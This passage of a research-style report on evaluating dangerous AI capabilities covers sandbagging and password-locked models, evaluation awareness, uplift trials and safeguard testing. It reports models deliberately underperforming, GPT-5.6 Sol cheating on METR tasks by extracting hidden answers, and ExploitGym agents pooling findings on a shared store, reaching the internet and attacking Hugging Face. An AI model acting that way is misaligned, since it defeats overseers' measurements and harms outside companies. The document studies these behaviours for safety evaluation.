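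Bowen and colleagues set out what a developer can conclude from each combination of results:

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | Probably safe to offer online or to release openly |
| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | Possibly safe now, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model |
| Dangerous ability | Refuses reliably | Possibly safe to offer online with restrictions, but the weights need protection |
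| Dangerous ability | Often complies | Not safe to release in any form without stronger safeguards |

They tried this on four models. As outsiders, they had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the released models almost never refused. GPT-4o and o1 answered 70–75% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. To measure compliance, they rewrote the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a filter classified as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of these, and the other three models complied with 10–15%.

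If the limit were 60% correct answers, GPT-4o and o1 would both exceed it but would need different responses. OpenAI would have to strengthen GPT-4o's safeguards before offering it at all, while for o1 it could concentrate on securing the weights. Testing ability alone would have led to the same response for both. The numbers are weak evidence, since 10–15% of 39 requests is only about four to six, and Bowen and colleagues present them as an illustration.

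One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, so if the version without refusals can't take over the network, the developer doesn't need to show that the product would refuse. That is correct for a single claim about a single model, provided the tested version had every tool the product has. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing whether the product refuses is still useful for planning, because it shows whether the safeguards would hold when a later model has the ability. They concede that producing a version without refusals creates a security risk, since someone could steal it.

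Their early 2025 survey of company reports found that developers rarely tested both versions, though OpenAI's o1 report set a partial example for others. SecureBio later tested variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with and without the production safeguards.

### Worst-case training of an open-weight model

Attackers can train an openly released model further, so before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as a capable attacker could. They assumed a technically expert group of attackers that had millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not have built such a model from scratch.

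The criminal group in the running example has $5,000 and could not do this itself. But people have already published versions of other open models with the refusals removed, and the group could download one. So for an open model, the group's own budget doesn't limit how much training has gone into the version it uses.

In biology, further training raised many scores, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It still did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and beat o3 by one point on the other. It did about as well as o3 on four tests by SecureBio. It also remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

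Training on security puzzles had little effect. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every model scored 0% on the simulated networks unless it had hints. The failures mostly came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker who searches published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an attacker on a live network would probably be noticed first.

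OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold in both areas, so the researchers placed even the worst-case gpt-oss below that threshold. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of existing open models without substantially advancing them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The comparison with other open models was cautious in that it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, because OpenAI gave the extra training only to its own model. The estimate of gpt-oss's maximum ability is less certain, because the agent software was basic and the security training contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in comparing a new model with existing ones, which is that a series of releases can reach a dangerous level through small steps. For example,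 ten models that each add three points would add 30 points in total, although each would look like a small change.

### Recovering a known hidden ability

A system could also fail without refusing, by giving wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Evaluators who meet a low score in an ordinary model have no way of knowing how much ability it hides, so researchers build models for which they do know. The usual kind is a password-locked model, which performs badly unless its prompt contains a certain word. The score with the password shows what the model can really do, and researchers can calculate how much of the hidden ability a method recovers without it:

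Recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 25% when locked and 85% with the password, a method that raises the locked model's score to 70% recovers 45 of the 60 percentage points, or three quarters of the hidden ability.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on such models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that, in that comparison, both prompting and further training could recover hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only further training worked on programming tasks. Activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it runs, failed.

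Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, made the problem harder by adding models with no hidden ability. One team prepared five models, two of which had some hidden ability, and a second team had to find those two. The second team used prompts, transcripts and measurements of internal activity, but classified only one model correctly. Its prompting results were badly misleading because models with no hidden ability also improved, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task.

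Further training elicited hidden ability much better. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task recovered everything that either model hid on that task. One model gained 35 points on capture-the-flag puzzles, although the password raised its score by only 13, so the demonstration must also have taught it something. A model that was hiding nothing gained 10 points on difficult science questions. A large gain after training is therefore poor evidence that a model was hiding ability. But to rule out a dangerous capability, evaluators only need to know how well the model can do, and an attacker who can train the model would benefit from both the recovered ability and the new learning.

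When a model underperformed on only one kind of task, the demonstration also had to come from that task. Training on a science question raised the capture-the-flag score of the model that underperformed on many tasks by 17 points, but the model that underperformed only on capture-the-flag puzzles gained almost nothing from training on other tasks. This seriously limits the method's use for dangerous capabilities, since evaluators may have no correct demonstration of a new kind of attack.

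Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, found that the same prompt can have opposite effects on two models. They instructed models to underperform, then tried to recover the models' knowledge of hazardous subjects. A prompt with five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 30% to 64% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 25% to 20%. Further training brought Mistral-24B to 59%, so evaluators who relied on the prompt would have missed most of its knowledge.

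However, prompting did better than further training on two password-locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. The table gives Le and colleagues' results as recovery and Niyigaba and colleagues' results as plain accuracy, so the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable.

| Study | Locked models | Prompting | Further training | Changing internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstätter and colleagues | Several, on multiple-choice and programming tasks | Worked on multiple-choice only | Worked on both | Steering failed |
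| Taylor and colleagues | Two based on Llama 3.3 70B | Unreliable | Full recovery from one demonstration | Random noise was unreliable |
| Le and colleagues | Eleven, on school science questions | Not compared | 90–103% recovery | 94–101% recovery |
| Niyigaba and colleagues | Two based on Mistral | 50–58% accuracy | 18–39% accuracy | 52% accuracy, with some training |

The poor result for further training may be due to the training examples, which Niyigaba and colleagues took from a general-knowledge test. Taylor and colleagues had already found that training on one task may not restore ability on another. Evaluators who try only one method can't tell whether a low score is due to the model or the method.

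### The disagreement about activation steering

A model's internal activity at any point is a list of numbers, and researchers can find a combination of them, called a "direction", that differs between honest answers and deliberate failures. Le and colleagues think earlier steering failed because it added a fixed amount along such a direction. They instead set the activity to the value it has when the model answers honestly.

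The distinction matters because the lock works like a switch. In one small Qwen model, the value was −28 when locked and +68 with the password. As the researchers raised it, accuracy stayed low until about +31, roughly 61% of the way, and then jumped. Setting the value to zero fell short of that point and recovered only about a third of the hidden ability on average, while setting it to the honest value recovered nearly all of it.

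They then tried the method on the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. It recovered 99% and 94% of the hidden ability in two Mistral models but only 44% in a Gemma model. On programming tasks, it recovered 92–105% in three models specialised for code. In a general-purpose model, it recovered 39% and lowered the model's score by 22 points when the password was present. The claim that steering fails is therefore too broad, but the new method isn't reliable enough for evaluators to use on its own.

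The method failed against a harder kind of lock, which disrupts the model's internal activity whenever the password is missing, though one scoring rule made it appear to work. When Le and colleagues looked only at which answer letter the model preferred, the method seemed to recover 89% of the hidden ability. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35%. The lower figure is the relevant one because an attacker needs usable instructions.

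Niyigaba and colleagues instead switched off selected attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text. In models instructed to underperform, this recovered more ability than switching off the same number of random heads. When the models were answering honestly, it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points. On the password-locked models, it added less than 1.5 points to what prompting achieved, and they reached the 52% in the table only by training adjustments to the heads. They didn't test steering along a direction, so their results don't settle the dispute.

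### Artificial and natural underperformance

All these rates come from models that researchers made to underperform, and cases that arise naturally could be easier or harder to uncover. Taylor and colleagues trained the behaviour directly into their models, so the models did not need to reason about it. A system that had to work out when to fail might reveal its plan in its written reasoning. It might also recognise attempts at elicitation and resist them, for example by performing well during training and badly afterwards.

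A model could also underperform by accident. A developer might try to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppress it, or might remove explicit refusals but leave a tendency to answer badly. The underperformance would not be part of a plan, and the model would probably resemble a password-locked model more than a scheming one.

Le and colleagues came somewhat closer to a natural case by rewarding models for wrong answers whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. They used no fixed password, and the final test worded the hint in a way the models had not seen. Their method still recovered 95–101% of the hidden ability in three model families. But when they trained models in a similar way to write out full answers, in three of four cases they failed to recover the ability without damaging the text.

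They also found that each way of producing underperformance used its own internal direction. A direction from models instructed to fail recovered almost nothing in password-locked models. To find the right direction in a model that underperforms naturally, evaluators would need a few honest answers from that model, and they would have no password to elicit them. Without the password, Le and colleagues recovered only about 28% of the hidden hazardous knowledge. Evaluators therefore can't use the high recovery rates as a margin of error for an ordinary model, but the rates are a good reason to try further training before concluding that a model lacks an ability.

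### Awareness of being tested

A system's awareness that it is being tested is a causal factor if it raises or lowers the result. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a method for measuring this awareness, notes that a model may deliberately underperform or use its knowledge of the test to cheat. Even the name of the test network, which seemed irrelevant to the criminal-group claim, could become a causal factor if the system infers from it that no real company is at risk.

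Models can often tell tests from ordinary use. In each of six open-weight models, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal signal that separated benchmark questions from real users' messages. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the signal scored above 0.7 in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of test awareness, and the strength of the signal hardly predicted which answers contained one. Evaluators who search only the written reasoning could therefore miss test awareness.

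During training, a model can also become more likely to say that it is being tested, as Apollo Research and OpenAI saw in an experimental training run in 2025. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess one advanced model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

How much this changes dangerous-capability scores is still unknown. No published measurement from 2026 appears to isolate the effect in an ordinary model. The nearest evidence concerns other outcomes:

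- Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, which concluded that awareness has a limited effect on models' behaviour.
- *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) studied Qwen3-32B on 55 safety prompts, with 500 runs per prompt in each setting. It reports that compliance is linked to the model's belief that it faces a capability test, which it distinguishes from the belief that it faces a safety test.
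- *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that a model's skill at recognising tests can differ substantially from the effect on its behaviour, so a high detection score doesn't show that the test results are wrong.

One of the models that Le and colleagues rewarded for failing tests scored 85% on ordinary questions and 4% when the prompt suggested an evaluation. This shows how large the effect could be when training makes a model act on its awareness of being tested, but not how often ordinary models do so.

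Evaluators could measure the effect of test awareness for the criminal-group claim by running the same attack on two copies of the network. One copy would have the names and files of a plausible company, and the other would be labelled as a test. The machines, flaws and defences would have to be identical, or a difference in difficulty could be mistaken for an effect of awareness. If the system succeeded in 40% of runs on the first copy and 25% on the second, the labels would have lowered its score from above the 30% threshold to below it. The realistic copy also matches the claim better, because a company under attack has no reason to label its network as a test.

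## Trials with human users

The criminal-group claim is about what three people can do with a system, so a failure by the system alone doesn't settle it. Laboratory work requires someone to handle the equipment, so the system can't do all of it alone. Evaluators need an uplift trial for both kinds of claim.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the actor in the threat model and randomly assign each one to work with or without AI. Both groups get the same task, time limit and other tools. Ideally, scorers don't know who had AI. If the groups are large enough, random assignment makes them similar in skill, motivation and other traits, so AI access is the likely cause of any clear difference in their results.

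*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends adding a third condition in which the AI works alone. If it does as well alone as with people, they may only be passing on its output. The paper's main measure is the uplift ratio:

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, and the paper treats this as a warning that AI has made a new capability possible. In a small trial, one lucky success would trigger the warning.

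The criminal-group claim requires a success rate of at least 30% with the system, so the ratio can't show whether it is true. The AI group's results test it directly. The comparison group shows how much the system contributes. If groups take over the network in 35% of attempts with AI and 33% without, the claim is true, but restricting the system would protect hardly anyone.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for such trials, several of which address problems specific to AI. People in the comparison group may secretly use a chatbot, and a developer may update the model halfway through the trial. The paper advises researchers to monitor what participants use and to use one version of the model throughout. If members of a team could share the AI's answers, researchers should assign whole teams, rather than individuals,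 to a condition.

The two papers disagree about how much evidence an effect requires. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a strict significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, which protects against false alarms. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* treats a missed danger as worse than a false alarm. It uses the more usual 0.05 and calls for trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter, such as a fivefold increase. The second approach seems better suited to dangerous capabilities, because developers may treat the absence of a significant difference as reassuring, and a stricter level makes that outcome more likely. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also calls for an equivalence test before anyone claims that a model is safe. This test checks whether the effect lies within limits that the researchers set in advance.

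### Novices in a physical laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The trial tested whether AI helps novices with the practical skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only.

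The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The laboratory was fully equipped, but they received only a goal for each task and had to work out the method and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers off. For the internet group, the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines.

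Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. They planned the trial for completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 27% and 12%. At the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a doubling, but much better evidence against a fivefold increase, because about 25 people in the AI group would then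 have finished instead of four.

After the trial, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more precise estimate. The estimated uplift was about 1.4 times for a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimated uplift was 1.32 times (interval 0.69 to 2.35). Pooling uses more of the data, but it assumes that results on one task are informative about the others. The researchers turned to it only because so few people had completed the tasks.

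The AI group had a more consistent advantage in partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. AI was less useful for assembling DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in text.

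### Larger effects on digital tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. They gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%.

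Zhang and colleagues describe the overall result as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio, where the odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. The accuracy rates themselves differ by a factor of about 3.5. In AISI's trial of written virus protocols, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). This is also an odds ratio, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the success rate with AI would be 54%, which is 2.7 times as high.

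The digital trial also has weaknesses. Much of the result depends on ten people, who answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between AI and no AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so some of the novices' lead over them may come from having more time. On one virology task, AI gave no advantage, with scores of 53.4% with it and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues think this is because everyone received the key scientific paper and did not have to search for it. If so, part of the uplift on other tasks came from AI helping people find information.

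Both trials mainly used models from mid-2025, so better models don't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that AI could do nearly all of the digital work. On most of those benchmarks, the best model working alone scored higher than novices who used AI. In the laboratory, participants had to carry out the advice by hand. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two trials, likewise suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Evidence that a novice can plan a procedure with the system is therefore only partial evidence that a novice can carry it out with the system.

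Other trials have been too small to support firm conclusions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory trials. One had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift, and the other had ten and found a trend in favour of AI. The paper also lists uplift ratios of 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, from a trial with little or no laboratory work.

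The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a newer trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with either Reflection's Beam or Kimi K3. The Beam users scored lower on a 14-part rubric. The trial was small, and because it involved no laboratory work, the scores don't show whether any of the plans would have worked. Reflection has begun laboratory trials, but no one appears to have published one with 2026 models. The estimate of 1.4 is therefore more than a year out of date, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst case.

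### When people are the targets

For some dangerous capabilities, the people who matter most are those the system acts on. To test whether an AI system can change people's minds, for example, researchers randomly assign some people to talk to an AI and others to talk to a human.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader by text, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

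AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win £1,000. In the second experiment, they also practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations, but they still moved opinions 4.1 points less than the AI did.

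The AI wrote nearly 300 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Length and speed together are therefore a causal factor, but whether to limit them depends on the claim being tested. A political campaign that used AI would also benefit from its speed, so evaluators should not limit speed when they test what a campaign could do. If the claim is that AI argues better than experts at the same length and pace, the limit is a defining factor, and this experiment does not support that claim.

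Attitudes don't always predict actions, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who re-rated their attitudes, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A claim about persuasion should therefore specify how soon after the conversation the effect matters. A shift of a few points on the day might matter to someone running a scam or a last-minute campaign, but it would matter much less to someone who needs people to hold a belief for a year.

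The result also depended on who was being persuaded. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people initially fairly opposed to the proposal and 3.7 points among those initially fairly favourable, perhaps because the latter had less room to become more favourable. All the targets were paid volunteers talking to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who would avoid such conversations may respond differently, and that the AI may have no advantage over someone the target already knows and trusts.

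### Which human factors the claim fixes

The table compares the fuller criminal-group claim with the two biology trials. The claim comes from a different field, but the same kinds of factors apply.

| Factor | Criminal-group claim | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Ordinary computing skills | At most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience | Little or no experience of complex biology experiments |
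| Team size | Three | One | One |
| Time | Two weeks per attempt | 156 hours over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Money and materials | $5,000 and free software | Equipped laboratory and materials | None needed |
| Training in AI use | Open | Four hours | Varied; some had experience in writing prompts |
| Motivation | Open | Hourly pay and a completion bonus | Mostly hourly pay with no bonus for good results |
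| Tools for comparison | Open | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |

The claim fixes the first four, so evaluators should match them. Team size is easy to overlook because most trials test individuals. Three people can divide the work and correct each other's mistakes, but they can also share a mistaken idea. Evaluators therefore can't calculate a team's success rate from individuals' results.

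The time participants are given helps define the capability being tested and also affects their performance, so it can determine whether a trial shows any uplift. Suppose AI helps people learn a technique in four weeks instead of six. A five-week trial would show a large difference in success, while an eight-week trial might show none. If the threat model allows the actor months but evaluators can run a trial for only a few weeks, they should at least record how far each participant got.

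The claim does not specify training in AI use, a causal factor that the actor can easily change. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have helped a model find the problem. Still, people who used AI more did no better at cell culture, so extra use alone may not help. The digital trial gives clearer evidence that novices missed some of what the models could do, because the models often did better on their own. Evaluators who want to rule out a capability should train participants thoroughly, since a criminal group can practise for as long as it likes.

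An attacker's motivation is harder to match. Volunteers paid by the hour may give up sooner than someone who expects a ransom, although they don't have to fear arrest. In the laboratory trial, 25 people left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. Among the 128 who attended regularly, 79.7% succeeded at cell culture with AI and 62.5% without it, a statistically significant difference. This group may be more like a determined attacker, but the comparison is less reliable because having AI could have affected who kept attending.

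The right comparison tools depend on the decision. A government that wants to know how much AI has increased the danger overall should compare AI with the internet without AI. A developer deciding whether to release a new model could compare it with the best model already available, as Reflection did with Kimi K3. Because the second comparison can hide a series of small increases in danger, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledged for gpt-oss, developers should report both if they have the resources.

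### Whether a trial measures the team or the system

Voudouris and colleagues, who treat capabilities as dispositions, doubt that uplift trials measure the AI system at all. When a group of people tries to hack a computer system with AI, they argue, the result depends even more on the people than on the AI. Sorting the groups by skill doesn't solve this, because team size, personality, motivation and knowledge of jailbreaks also affect the result.

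Random assignment partly addresses this objection. If the participants are unusually talented, both groups will be, and the difference between their results still estimates the effect of AI access. One group may be more talented than the other by chance, but the confidence interval accounts for that.

However, the difference is only an average for the kind of people in the trial. Suppose AI adds 30 percentage points to the success rate of people with some training in biology and nothing to that of complete novices. The same AI system would then produce an average uplift of 3 points if one participant in ten has such training, and 15 points if half do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience changed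 the effect, but they could check this only for cell culture, and 84% of their participants were near the bottom of the experience scale.

An average can also hide a rare but serious effect. If AI enables one person in fifty to complete a procedure they would otherwise have failed, the success rate rises by 2 percentage points. A trial with 153 people would almost certainly miss this increase, but it could matter a great deal if thousands of people might try the procedure.

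The objection is right that the success rate in an uplift trial is not a property of the bare model. But it has much less force against the criminal-group claim, which is explicitly about a particular kind of team with a particular system. Voudouris and colleagues themselves list a model in use by people as something researchers can choose to measure, provided they say so. *Principles and Guidelines* concludes that researchers should state which people, tasks and AI system their findings cover, and treat a single trial as evidence about that combination only.

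Researchers can't recruit criminals, so they will always have to extrapolate from volunteers. To rule out a capability, they can recruit biology graduates instead of novices, or professional penetration testers instead of criminals.

### Materials and the case for harder trials

Participants in the laboratory trial didn't have to buy equipment, find suppliers or set up a laboratory. They also did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project. Hong and colleagues therefore warn that their results don't show whether a novice could complete such a project independently.

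In CSIS's account, harm becomes feasible once an actor has enough resources. Every actor starts with some, such as money, expertise or a laboratory, and AI can add others. AI can help design an experiment but can't provide the biological materials, so the same model may make harm feasible for a well-equipped laboratory while leaving a novice far from it. In one of CSIS's examples, researchers used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria, made nearly 300 of them, and found 16 that worked. They needed specially trained models, DNA synthesis, extensive laboratory screening and their own expertise.

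As with software tools, evaluators should supply only the materials that the actor described in the claim could get. A trial in an equipped laboratory suits a claim about someone who works in one, but it probably overstates the success rate of someone who starts without equipment or materials.

A trial of the laboratory stage alone may also understate the uplift, because AI could help a novice get the materials too. If AI doubled the novice's chance of getting them and doubled the chance of then succeeding in the laboratory, it would quadruple the chance of doing both, but the trial would show only a doubling.

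This is one reason to make trials harder. Another is that success in an easy trial doesn't settle whether the model is dangerous, so a developer may hesitate to delay a release or pay for expensive safeguards. A more convincing trial would give novices a sum of money and several months to produce a harmless virus from start to finish, including finding the equipment and suppliers. CSIS similarly wants tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a model.

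The drawback is that fewer people finish a harder task, so researchers need more participants to detect the same relative uplift. Let p₀ be the success rate without AI and p₁ the rate with it. For a 90% chance of detecting an improvement at the 0.05 level, each group needs roughly

n = 8.57 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

participants, where 8.57 follows from the chosen level and the 90% chance. If AI doubles a success rate of 20%, this gives about 86 people per group. For a doubling from 6.6%, the rate in Hong and colleagues' internet group, it gives about 350, and for a doubling from 1%, about 2,500.

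Evaluators can reduce the cost of a trial by supplying the materials at first, as with the stolen password, and adding the search for them only if novices often complete the laboratory work. Novices using mid-2025 models rarely completed it. Scoring intermediate steps also lets researchers learn from participants who don't finish.

Materials are a smaller obstacle for the criminal group, which can do everything online with mostly free software. A single trial could therefore cover the whole attack, from choosing the tools to gaining control of the network. It would still be expensive. If teams succeeded in 15% of attempts without AI and 30% with it, the formula would require about 130 teams in each condition, or roughly 780 people in total for two weeks. At $5,000 per team, the attack budgets alone would come to $1.3 million.

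## Case reports on network access, isolation and scoring

In the summer of 2026, four organisations reported evaluations in which a factor they had overlooked or underestimated made the score hard to interpret, or led AI agents to act against real companies and people. Unlike in an experiment or a trial, the researchers had not chosen to vary these factors.

### Three time horizons for one model

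In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The suite has over 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts such runs:

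| Runs with cheating count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond the suite's reliable range |

All three rows cover the same model and runs, but each measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how long a task the model can complete within the rules. Transformer notes that GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos by that measure. The figure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures what the model can get the scoring program to accept. That probably overstates its ability, since a real software project rarely has a hidden answer to find.

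Dropping the runs, which resembles Harding and Sharadin's advice to discard outputs that aren't directed at the task, was less neutral than it looks. It left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

The same runs can support three verdicts, depending on how evaluators score cheating. Suppose a system takes over the test network without cheating in three runs out of ten, fails in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if evaluators drop those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. More runs would make each figure more precise but wouldn't help evaluators choose between them. The scoring rule is therefore a defining factor, and evaluators have to state what counts as success in the capability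 claim.

Copying METR's rule would not be enough for the criminal-group claim. Evaluators should count a run as a success if the system gets in through a flaw that the network's designers didn't know about. That departs from the designers' plan, but it would serve the group just as well. If the system reads the answer from the scoring program, evaluators should count the run as a failure, because a real company's network has no scoring program.

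METR believes that the prompts in the agent software and the exact wording of the instructions can also change how often a model cheats. It considered none of the three estimates robust. METR concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, although METR says the company's review did not change any.

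### Agents that were supposed to work alone

In July, while OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models exploit given software flaws, agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

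OpenAI had assumed that each agent would work alone and without direct internet access. However, all the agents installed software from the same internal store, which didn't keep their activity separate. Agents used it as a message board and as a route to the internet. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

Isolation between agents was a defining factor, because a claim about one agent's abilities is different from a claim about 1,200 agents that share their discoveries. METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a long time to work. Sharing also makes the usual statistics unreliable, because evaluators can't treat runs as independent attempts if an agent in one run can read what another has found.

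OpenAI also assumed that the tasks had solutions. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been answered correctly by any model, yet OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Whether a task was solvable therefore probably affected what the agents did, and it also affects the score. If all 198 tasks are impossible, the highest score possible without cheating is 78%, and GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5% would mean that it solved about 62% of the solvable tasks, assuming it took the same set.

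According to METR, ExploitGym's developers give a higher estimate, that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw. If both figures describe the same tasks, either the developers' estimate is too high or some of the correct answers were obtained without exploiting the intended flaw.

The instructions allowed agents to exploit only the specified flaw. The agents had read the benchmark's research paper and expected the scorer to check their transcripts for use of that flaw. But METR understands that OpenAI's version accepted the right answer however an agent obtained it. An evaluator who looked only at scores could therefore have credited an agent with an attack it never carried out.

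The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer also mattered. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. A large computing budget gave them time to try. OpenAI had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products do, to measure their maximum ability. Agents with more reasoning were more likely to join the message board.

METR's account also has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, could not query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, and relied on AI agents that were often unreliable to read most of the transcripts.

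### A prompt that described the network wrongly

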